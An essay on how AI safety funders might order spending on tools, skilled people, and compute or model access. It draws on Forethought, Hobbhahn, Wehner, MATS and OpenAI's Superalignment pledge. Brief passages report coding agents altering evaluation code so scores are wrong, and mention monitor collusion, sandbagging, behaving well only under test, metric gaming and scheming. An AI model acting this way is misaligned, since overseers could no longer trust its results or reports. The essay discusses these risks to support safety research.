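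Decay is the rate at which an input loses usefulness as models and methods change. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling staff raises output to 1.71, but only to 1.5 if the tools lose half their usefulness while the new staff are in training.

Uncertainty means that the funder does not know, when paying for an input, how useful it will turn out to be. The order of purchases therefore depends partly on keeping options open, as well as on scheduling. For example, a team may spend a year building a grader that reads a model's written-out reasoning, then find that the developer of the next model no longer shows that reasoning to outsiders.

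## The case for building tools first

Some tools take longer to build than AI developers take to release a better model. A safety team that starts writing its test software on the day a new model is released may finish months later, after the developer has replaced that model. This mismatch is the starting point of the case for paying for tools first, so that software, datasets and test suites exist before the people and models that will make full use of them.

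*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case. Its "AI tools" are mostly finished applications, such as an AI system that forecasts new technologies. But much of what it recommends building now, including datasets and benchmarks (standard tests with a score), counts as tools in the narrower sense of things safety researchers use.

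### Why a few months could matter

The first of the argument's three steps is that some AI applications would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Some would help people foresee problems, and others would help rivals reach agreements or verify treaties. A third group targets particular dangers, for instance by screening for pandemic viruses or automating safety research. If AI systems could do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem that now looks impossible might become solvable with enough compute. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that some applications could also do harm, for example if better coordination tools helped a small group seize power.

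The second step is that people can change when an application arrives. Markets will supply most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But markets leave gaps and need time to work, so people might bring an application forward by a few weeks or months where its commercial value is obvious, and by many months or even years where it isn't. These estimates are judgements, without data on how far anyone has moved such a date in the past.

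Finally, small changes in timing can matter a lot while AI is improving quickly. Suppose that AI models will be able to help design a pandemic virus in month 24, and that a reliable screening system will arrive in month 27. Finishing the screening system four months sooner would put it in place a month before the models gain that ability. If the gap were a year, the same four months would only shorten the exposed period from twelve months to eight. The argument is strongest when the two dates are close, which is hard to predict. An early application can also matter because people build later ones on it.

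Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer speeding up a helpful capability over delaying a dangerous one. Speeding up provokes less opposition, and one group can do it alone, whereas a developer who holds back may lose ground to another who doesn't.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such applications, and that the share should later rise to more than half. They don't derive the 30% from anything, and it would require many staff who could be doing other safety work.

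### What people can prepare in advance

An application needs a capable model, but it also needs data, scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs), an interface and willing users. If it needs all of these in fixed proportions, it comes into use on the latest of their dates:

$$t_{\text{use}} = \max\left(t_{\text{model}},\ t_{\text{data}},\ t_{\text{scaffolding}},\ t_{\text{interface}},\ t_{\text{users}}\right)$$

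Safety funders can do little to change when the model arrives, because that depends on general AI progress. If everything else is ready by then, people can use the capability immediately. Finishing a tool earlier gains nothing in this formula and gives the tool longer to go out of date. So the argument supports starting each tool one lead time before the model it needs is expected, which is a weaker claim than "build everything now". If a tool takes two years to build and its model is expected in one, work should have started a year ago.

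The case for starting early is probably strongest for datasets. Developers use task-specific data to train models further on a particular kind of work, but little such data exists for safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest saving intermediate products of research, such as working notes and conversations. Published papers usually leave out failed attempts, which are hard to reconstruct years later.

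A good evaluation scheme speeds up work on a task because automated training can improve a model against a score without a person judging each attempt, and because developers like to have a target. But a model trained to score well on one task may also improve at others, including undesirable ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would prefer metrics with little of this spillover.

Scaffolding can considerably improve a model's performance on a task, though the next model may make it unnecessary. Advocates of building tools first think scaffolding can still be worth building if the improvement comes during a critical period or lets people produce useful data sooner. Other applications face obstacles that have little to do with AI. The interface may be too awkward, or an institution may distrust the product or lack the necessary privacy safeguards.

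*Automating AI Safety* (2025) describes tests of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, on software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. With popular packages such as PyTorch, the agents made small errors, like using an argument that some versions lack. With niche safety packages, they misunderstood what the software was for and how it fitted together, presumably because their training data contained so little of it. They also sometimes altered the evaluation code while fixing an unrelated error, which made scores too high or too low. The proposed remedies include guides that an agent writes from its own mistakes, and sandboxes in which most of an experiment is already in place and the agent may change only certain files. Each remedy should take one week to three months to develop. How much they help is unclear, and the paper recommends prioritising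 benchmarks that could measure this.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a larger example. Four AI agents first survey earlier methods. Five more then work in parallel on the same fault in a model's behaviour, each for up to 48 hours. They read a shared leaderboard, propose methods and train the model within a fixed budget. A monitor has to approve their code, and a separate evaluator withholds some of the test data from them. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, but only on faults that already had a benchmark, without which the agents would have had no score to improve.

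### Pipelines now, research later

Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, with some adaptation to each case. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. In April 2025, he thought that AI could already run many safety pipelines. He was much more sceptical about research automation, but thought people could prepare for it.

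Most of his example pipelines start from a conceptual problem that has already been solved. Once interpretability researchers know how to find features (patterns inside a model that seem to stand for something), an AI system can label thousands of them and check the labels for errors. Anthropic, an AI company, showed in 2022 that a language model could write large sets of simple test questions. Next, AI would generate complex test environments, and then agents would improve them continuously while people decide which dangers to test for.

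An ideal pipeline would improve safety work on the day a new model comes out, much as coding assistants improve when their makers switch to a better model. In monitoring, for example, one model checks the actions of another. Before the new model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches, deliberately underperforms in tests or is badly misaligned. The team also sets up the procedures that will use the model, such as automated attacks that search for weaknesses. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests in order and, if the model passes, uses it in the procedures.

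Hobbhahn would also build the tools in a particular order, starting with whatever the rest of a safety argument depends on. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested, so he wants methods for measuring or reducing that awareness before anyone relies on alignment tests.

For research automation, he recommends preparing metrics and project proposals. If automated researchers produce thousands of ideas, people will have little time to understand each one, and the AI may be trying to game whatever measure they use. Detailed proposals matter more when projects become easy to carry out, at least in fields where many can run side by side. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends compiling research agendas and experimental protocols in advance, along with limits on how much authority to hand to AI systems. This preparation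 takes good researchers' time but very little compute.

Hobbhahn's line between the two kinds of automation has shifted since 2025. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* chose and invented methods rather than just running a fixed procedure. People had still done the preparation he recommended by choosing the problems and the measures of success.

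He also sketches a $2.5 million budget for an organisation that would automate one safety method. Staff would cost $1 million, compute during development $1.1 million, and a series of test runs, each about twice as large as the one before, $400,000. If results improved predictably with compute, the funder would pay for bigger runs. If they didn't, the funder would close the organisation or try again. Since this tool-building project would spend 40% of its budget on staff and 60% on compute, "tools first" is mostly a view about what the first staff and compute should work on.

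### Delays in putting AI to use

*Automating AI Safety* argues that even if better AI can soon build all these tools itself, people will still need time to integrate it into real projects. The paper quotes a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who optimistically imagines AI making research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast the next. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of work, 11 more than without the AI. Greenblatt thinks half the benefit might be lost, which would leave about six extra years.

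On these numbers, a month's delay in the second year loses about nine months of research at today's pace. Reducing the loss from a half to a third would gain almost two years of research at that pace. But Greenblatt's figure of a half also includes the added burden of working safely and the difficulty of speeding up safety research, so ready-made tools would reduce only part of it.

The delays could be long. Hobbhahn lists tasks that extra cognitive labour would speed up very little, such as improving physical security, changing an organisation's norms, and persuading a company to spend scarce compute on safety. A reader who replied to his post thought that setting up the infrastructure for automated safety research could take more than two years. That reader was raising money for an organisation to do this work, so the estimate should be discounted somewhat. *Building AI Research Fleets*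 (2025) argues that AI companies are already developing both the software and the working habits for automated research, and that safety researchers need to adapt too. Outside research, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warns that the US government is adopting AI slowly and may later rush it in after a crisis.

Delay is especially harmful if each generation of AI has to help make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which people and copies of one AI agent do the research needed to align its successor. The hope is that the gap between generations stays small enough for the current agent to manage. If integrating an agent into safety work takes longer than developing its successor, the successor arrives before the agent has helped. Good tools could shorten that delay, but the plan also requires that the first agent isn't scheming,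 that is, hiding its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

### Wehner's forecast

Building tools first matters more if safety research would otherwise fall behind capability research. In January 2026 Jan Wehner forecast that AI will speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If so, more powerful models will by default arrive before the methods for making them safe.

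Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A higher score means that AI should speed the area up more easily. Each score combines his judgement with ratings from three AI models, with more weight on his judgement. The table averages the scores over the five safety areas and over the five capability areas.

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
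|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

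His main reason is that safety researchers get less clear feedback. A capability researcher can usually see whether a score went up, while a safety researcher may not know whether a model is honest or merely looks honest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. But the areas differ a lot. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, while alignment theory scores 4.04. Work on better algorithms for the first stage of training, a capability area, scores below three of the safety areas because it needs so much compute.

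Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He is unsure of both the scores and the weights, and doubling the weight on compute would cut the gap between the averages from 1.24 to 0.14. He also leaves out how easily people can split the work, where human decisions would delay it, and whether researchers would change fields. AI might also speed up everything at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less. One reply to the forecast argues that task length should favour safety research, because many safety experiments can use tasks of minutes or hours, while capability researchers will increasingly need to run slow tests on week-long tasks.

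Most of the gap comes from feedback. If safety research had feedback as clear as capability research has, and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink from 1.24 to 0.06. This matters to funders because feedback is the factor that tools can most directly change. Wehner therefore recommends building test environments and deliberately misaligned models on which researchers can try out their methods. These will only help if the new measures reflect safety accurately, because a clear but misleading score would speed up research in the wrong direction.

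### Markets, better models and the tools worth building early

Forethought's appendices contain the main objections to its proposal. Markets may already have taken the best opportunities. Even where they haven't, a foundation that funds an application may only displace private investment, so that total spending returns to what it would have been. AI may also later make the same work so cheap that there is little gain from doing it early.

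Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a crucial time. Funders can also choose applications with little commercial appeal, or work that AI will be slow to take over, such as work that needs human participants or biological experiments. Forethought adds that a successful demonstration may also attract more private money. This is hard to reconcile with choosing applications that have little commercial appeal, since those are unlikely to attract investors even after a successful demonstration.

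The objection that better models could make today's safety tools obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software, seems harder to answer. Hobbhahn expects this to happen to almost everything people build in preparation, once AI matches the best human safety researchers. He wants the tools anyway, to gain a head start of months or years in using each model to make the next one safer. Forethought recommends building for the near future and choosing general products, such as datasets, over scaffolding for one model. But building for the near future favours tools that people can build quickly, and the lead-time argument was about tools that take a long time to build. If a scaffold will be obsolete nine months from now, it gives six months of use if it takes three months to build, and none if it takes ten.

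Another worry is that tools for safety research may speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for tools like negotiation software but could be significant for automated research, where it would be a drawback for anyone who wants AI to arrive later. *Automating AI Safety* considers the risk low for its own proposals, because they mainly help agents use niche packages that the agents don't know well and that capability researchers rarely use.

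Records and datasets of safety research are least affected by these objections. They don't depend on a particular model, companies have little commercial reason to collect them, and some can only be collected while the work is going on. Test suites with secret test data also hold up well, at least until models can pass or recognise them, and they address the weak feedback that drives Wehner's forecast. Project proposals, guides to safety packages and small sandboxes may not last long, but they are cheap enough to be worth funding anyway. A large engineering project is a worse investment unless much other work depends on it, because a team that waits may be able to hand most of it to AI.

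The case for funding general-purpose scaffolding and interfaces is the weakest. AI companies have strong reasons to build them anyway, and the next model may make them unnecessary. Wehner also expects AI to speed up work on agent scaffolding more easily than work in any other area, and he counts it as capability research. A foundation that funds a better general research agent for safety reasons is therefore probably advancing capability research as well as safety.

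## The case for recruiting and training people first

If a funder should start paying for each input one lead time before the project that needs it, the input that takes longest to produce comes first. For most safety projects, that is probably skilled people. Suppose a large study of deception in AI models is to begin in January 2031. It needs a lead researcher who takes four years to train, a grader that takes nine months to build and compute that takes a month to arrange. The training has to start in January 2027, but the grader can wait until April 2030 and the compute until December 2030. If the funder starts with the grader in January 2027, it will be finished that year, but nobody will be ready to use it until 2031.

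Another reason to recruit and train people first is that they decide what tools and compute are used for. Someone has to choose whether a grader should look for lies about finished work or for deliberately poor performance in tests, and a funder who pays for the grader before hiring that person has to guess which to target. People also adapt better than software does. When a new model makes a grader useless, the engineer who built it can build another.

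This argument is weaker where the funder can hire people who are already trained. An experienced software engineer from another industry might be useful within months, sooner than some tools could be built. So the case for funding people first depends on which kinds of staff the field lacks and whether money can increase their number.

### A funder short of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects them to exceed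 $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Yet the head of this grantmaking writes that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Coefficient Giving also argues that money organisations receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to expand, hire and plan. It expects a wave of new philanthropic funding, of uncertain size and date, and wants organisations to grow beforehand so that they can use it well. This seems right, but Coefficient Giving gives no data on how long growth takes or how much harm a delay does.

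Coefficient Giving's growth suggests that grantmakers' time limits funding less than one might expect. It raised its commitments about sixfold in two years, partly by hiring, but also by making bigger grants, shortening investigations and requiring fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Large grants require fewer decisions per dollar than small ones. It will take years to find out whether the faster decisions are as good.

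*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by the head of one of Coefficient Giving's teams, puts the shortage more strongly. A new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The most time-consuming part of the job is creating new organisations, which involves identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping with the launch. Founders are scarce too, but according to the post, grantmakers can find more of them by searching for longer.

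The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

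The author replied that an organisation could be doing well and still lack money for several reasons:

- It may want funders other than Coefficient Giving, whose money is scarcer.
- It may have worthwhile uses for more money that fall below Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It may have found room to grow only since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- Its request may be waiting in the queue.

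More grantmakers would fix the last two, which supports the claim that staff time is the limit, but would not fix the first two. An organisation that wants to depend less on its main funder needs more money, and a project below the standard will go unfunded however many people assess it. The reply did answer the comparison with the other fund, which mostly chooses among applications and so needs far less time per grant than a funder that starts new organisations. Alexander still seems right that parts of the field lack money, even though its largest funder has more than it can spend carefully.

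He also asked why bright young applicants couldn't fill the gap. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, had earlier told him that the shortage was of people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others. The post's author partly disagreed, because several grantmakers had joined straight from university and directed a lot of money within 18 months. But a team can take on only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers.

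### Fellows, supervisors and generalists

Research organisations report the same difficulty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. In these short programmes, junior researchers carry out a project under a mentor. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field is not short of people who want to start.

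MATS Research, which runs one of the more prestigious fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that a major bottleneck for technical organisations is the scarcity of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organisations with money to spare therefore still hire only people who need little supervision. They trust an endorsement from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications, since a bad hire would use up supervision that they can't replace. (Some larger organisations were an exception. They had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.)

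The sample is small, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It reported impressions rather than counts, and it spoke to relatively few people in governance. It was also asking for donations when it published the results, although saying that organisations can't absorb its graduates fast enough would be unlikely to help it raise money.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on every relevant document from roughly the past three years that its author could find in late April 2026, plus five interviews with senior operations staff. The author had been in the field for only four months, and warns that much of the material comes from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. The review relies heavily on the MATS interviews for its findings on supervision, which is partly why the two sources agree on that subject. The table summarises the reported position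 for each kind of staff.

| Kind of staff | Reported position in 2026 | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical researchers | Plentiful | Little data on how many fellows stay in the field |
| Senior researchers and research managers | Scarce, which limits how many juniors can join | Rests largely on 23 interviews |
| Policy and governance staff | Demand for technical knowledge combined with policy experience | Very few recent public sources |
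| Generalists | Many applicants, few whom employers consider suitable | Mostly anecdotes and a handful of interviews |
| Grantmakers | 30 to 60 worldwide, too few for the money available | Much of it comes from one funder's staff |
| Founders and leaders | Probably scarce | No systematic data |

Generalists run programmes, recruit, organise and manage. Organisations can usually hire from outside the field for jobs such as finance or law. But a programme manager or fieldbuilder needs to know who is working on what, and the fellowships that teach this select strongly for research skills. Senior candidates are the hardest to find, because employers mostly meet committed beginners or experienced managers with little interest in AI safety. This shortage can also hold up research, since an organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise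 afford.

It is unclear how much of the shortage comes from employers looking in too few places. One reader of the review pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in fieldbuilding, and that tens of thousands of people do such work. The author replied that these people exist but are hard to find because they share no obvious group or job title. On this account, the problem is the expense of finding people rather than a lack of them, and a funder could pay for the search fairly quickly.

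### Supervision as a limit on growth

Absorptive capacity is how much new money or how many new people a field or organisation can use well in a given period. If it is limited by supervision, it grows only as fast as the field produces or recruits supervisors.

Suppose a field has 100 people who can supervise. Each can train two juniors at a time, training takes three years, and half of the juniors become supervisors. If nobody leaves, the field will have 200 supervisors after three years, a growth rate of 26% a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's commitments have been growing by roughly 140% a year. In this example, paying for another thousand juniors would produce no extra supervisors, because every existing supervisor is already training two. If each could train three without a loss of quality, the field would have 250 supervisors after three years. Recruiting 50 experienced people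 from universities or industry would raise the initial capacity by half once they knew the field well enough to supervise.

These numbers are invented, but they show where money could help. A funder can pay for assistants who take administrative work off senior researchers, and for research managers, who supervise other people's projects instead of leading their own. As *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so hiring research managers may be the quickest way to add supervision. If the best researchers became full-time managers instead, the field would lose their own research.

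Grantmaking teams have grown much faster than the field in the example. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same period. The review's author guesses that faster growth might have reduced quality, but says that no funder has reported this. Both teams started small and could hire people other organisations had trained. The whole field can't grow that way indefinitely, because experienced hires often come from other organisations in the field.

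### Research budgets that grew faster than the supply of scientists

Governments have run into this problem on a larger scale. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from an identity. If people are the only input to research, then

$$E = N \times w$$

where $E$ is spending, $N$ is the number of researchers and $w$ is their average pay. A government that raises $E$ may get more researchers, better-paid researchers or some of each. If the number of scientists is fixed in the short run, all of the new money goes into pay. Each laboratory can truthfully report that its grant allowed it to hire someone, while the country as a whole does no more research than before.

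Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American pay data to show that government research spending raises scientists' and engineers' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence. Salaries make up most research spending and the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so earlier estimates of how well such spending works may be 30% to 50% too high. Employers without government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

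Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that an 11% rise in federal research spending as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984 raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Roughly, an employer whose pay budget rises by 11% while wages rise by 6.2% can afford about 4.5% more people. Some accounts overstate Goolsbee's result, such as Postrel's (1999) *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, which says that most of the money went to higher salaries. In his own summary, Goolsbee claims only that "a significant fraction" did. Postrel also reports that he concedes higher pay may eventually draw more people into science.

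Later evidence on private research is more encouraging. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used data from many rich countries and from French firms, and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5% to 6%. An earlier summary of their work, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, attributes the private increase to growth in research employment as well as higher labour costs. So crowding out is not inevitable, at least when firms have time to respond.

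Romer proposed paying directly to increase the supply of trained people, through university training grants and graduate fellowships, instead of subsidising employers who compete for the same people. This is close to the case for funding people first. But AI safety already has fellowships, and the 2026 evidence suggests that they produce more beginners than organisations can supervise. To follow his advice, funders would therefore have to pay for whatever turns a beginner into someone who can lead a project.

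Two features of AI safety should make money more effective there than in Goolsbee's data. The field can recruit from the much larger pool of machine-learning engineers, so its supply of staff should respond more to pay. Compute also takes a larger share of the budget than equipment did in American university research, where Romer puts it at 5% to 7%, and higher salaries don't absorb that share. But safety groups compete with AI companies for staff, which is why Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. A raise that draws someone from capability research adds a person to safety, while one that moves a researcher between two safety groups mostly raises research costs for both.

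### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US funder of basic biological research. Its annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This was an increase of 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but only 66% after adjusting for biomedical research prices, which had risen faster. Growth then stopped almost at once, and by 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's value to 6.6% below its 2004 level.

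Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that laboratories used the money to take on many more postdocs, who have doctorates and work on temporary contracts, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. (The gap is smaller in other figures from the study, where senior life-science faculty grew by 13% during the period and postdocs in biology by 18%.) Much of the increase in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained abroad. The supply of junior researchers therefore grew quickly, but largely because other countries had already paid for their training.

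Much of the new money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new standard grants rose by 30%, and their average value rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation.

The effect on science is hard to detect. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, and biology and medicine did not take a larger share of the country's scientific papers. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers would miss any improvement in quality. They conclude only that the NIH probably got less from a sudden increase than it would have from a gradual one.

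They explain this with adjustment costs that rise faster than the size of the change. Opening five laboratories in the same year causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If the cost rises with the square of the number, opening all five at once costs 25 units, and opening one a year for five years costs 5. Their model also tracks the number of active scientists:

$$K_t = I_t + (1-\delta)K_{t-1}$$

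Here $K_t$ is the number of scientists in year $t$, $I_t$ is the number who enter that year, and $\delta$ is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 5% leave each year, and funders want 2,000 within five years. The field must take in 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year to stay that size, so almost two-thirds of the training places go unused and the people who run them have no work. If the same growth is spread over ten years, the field needs at most 195 entrants a year, and its intake later falls by about half.

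This is roughly what young biologists experienced. First-time applicants won 1,720 standard NIH awards in 2003 and 1,384 in 2006, although they submitted more proposals. Researchers who feared losing their laboratories wrote more applications, which left them less time to review other people's. The surge in money thus eventually overloaded the people who decided where it should go, and Coefficient Giving already reports a shortage of people to make such decisions.

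Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that funders choose a sustainable size for a field and approach it smoothly, with reserves that keep researchers employed if budgets level off. Safety funders may have good reason to move faster. If AI could transform the world within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, a ten-year expansion would finish too late, and some waste is acceptable for the sake of speed. But growing now in expectation of a later wave of donations repeats the risky part of the NIH's experience if the donations don't come. Multi-year grants, such as Coefficient Giving's three-year renewal for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reduce this risk somewhat.

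Short timelines also weaken one of Freeman and Van Reenen's arguments for investing in people. Freeman and Van Reenen would favour young researchers over equally competent older ones because a grant increases its holder's skill as well as producing findings, and a young scientist has 20 or so years left to use that skill. If only the next five years matter, most of this advantage disappears, and an experienced recruit who needs six months to learn the field is a better use of money than a student who needs four years.

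### Which roles AI would replace

The people MATS Research interviewed expected organisations to need fewer junior staff to write code and run experiments within two to five years. They expected more demand for people with research taste, which means the ability to pick promising questions and drop unpromising ones without constant guidance. They also expected strategic judgement, working with other people and directing AI systems to become more important. These changes are narrower than the one raised in an obvious objection to paying for years of training, which is that AI may be able to do the work by the time the training ends.

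Their experience with coding tools was part of the reason. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. MATS calls this a paradox because a tool that makes coding easier also raises the standard for new employees.

At the time of the interviews, organisations mostly wanted researchers of the type MATS calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. The AI agents that outperformed experienced researchers on known faults in a model's behaviour were doing the work of Iterators.

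Supervision could become scarcer if AI agents let junior researchers run more experiments than senior researchers can check. If a senior researcher now checks 20 experiments a month from five juniors, and agents let each junior run ten times as many, there are 200 results to check. Unless AI can reliably do the checking too, the senior researcher must either spend a tenth as long on each result or leave most unchecked. Grantmakers face a similar increase if cheap AI labour makes more proposals feasible. Policy work may change more slowly, because much of it consists of building relationships with officials and learning how a particular institution makes decisions. It is unclear whether information security will need more or fewer people, since AI models that are good at hacking may replace some defenders while creating more work for the rest.

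These forecasts deserve some scepticism. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its equivalent report from 2024 held up, though its impression was that the main categories had survived. The interviews date from late 2025, and AI coding agents have improved a lot since. Most of the interviewees were also senior themselves, which may have biased them towards predicting that seniority would remain valuable.

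Organisations must decide whether to keep hiring beginners as AI takes over junior work. Today's senior researchers acquired their judgement largely by doing that work. An organisation that stops hiring juniors frees up senior staff time now, but trains nobody to supervise later. This would be harmless if AI soon did the senior work as well, but damaging if AI stalled at the junior level for a decade. Beginners might learn some of the same judgement by directing AI agents under close supervision, but this would take up senior staff time, which is already short.

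MATS's interviewees suggested some improvements that avoid this problem by making better use of people who are already trained. Mentors could write standard evaluations of each fellow's research taste, speed and independence, so that employers don't have to rely on personal contacts. Four-week work trials could screen four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship, though they would produce less research. Both would take months rather than years to set up. A funder who puts people first could reasonably start with these two measures and with recruiting experienced managers, then expand training for beginners as supervisors become available.

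## The case for securing compute and model access first

A trained researcher without compute or permission to study the relevant model can write proposals but can't run most experiments. If senior researchers are as scarce as employers report, leaving one idle for months is a serious waste. One view is therefore that funders should secure compute and model access before they train anyone or build anything.

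The CES formula shows when securing compute first would be right. Suppose a field has four units each of tools and staff but only one of compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Its output is 2. Doubling staff raises output to 2.18, while doubling compute raises it to 3.

The reason to secure compute and model access early is that other people want them too. A shortage alone is a reason to buy compute, but not necessarily to buy it early. Chips serving paying customers cannot run safety experiments at the same time, and once an AI company has divided its chips among product teams, a safety team can get more only by taking them from another team. A developer can also supervise only a limited number of outsiders inside its systems, and the terms it agrees with the first of them will probably become the starting point for the rest. A funder who waits until the researchers are trained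 and the graders are finished may find that others have already taken the available compute and access.

Funders can usually buy compute, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a closed one, and it can refuse however much a funder offers. The case for securing model access early is therefore much stronger than the case for securing compute early.

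### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to claim compute for safety in advance. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the problem of how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team had a four-year goal. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

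OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If its compute tripled every year (a rate invented for illustration), that fifth would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to the new team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

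The timetable was even vaguer. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, the team never learned what the promise meant. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Kahn spoke to six such people, all anonymously, and all of them said the team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) between budgets, its leaders routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Under the loosest of the three timetables, 1% or 2% in the first year might not have broken the promise,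 so the team could plan very little around it.

The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, by Holmes, reports that the company said it had moved them into its broader research arm.

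This is decent evidence that good researchers achieve less without compute. But it counts against the claim that asking for compute early secures it, because the team had a public promise from the start and its actual supply still depended on internal politics. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had been there all along. Sutskever was also the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share.

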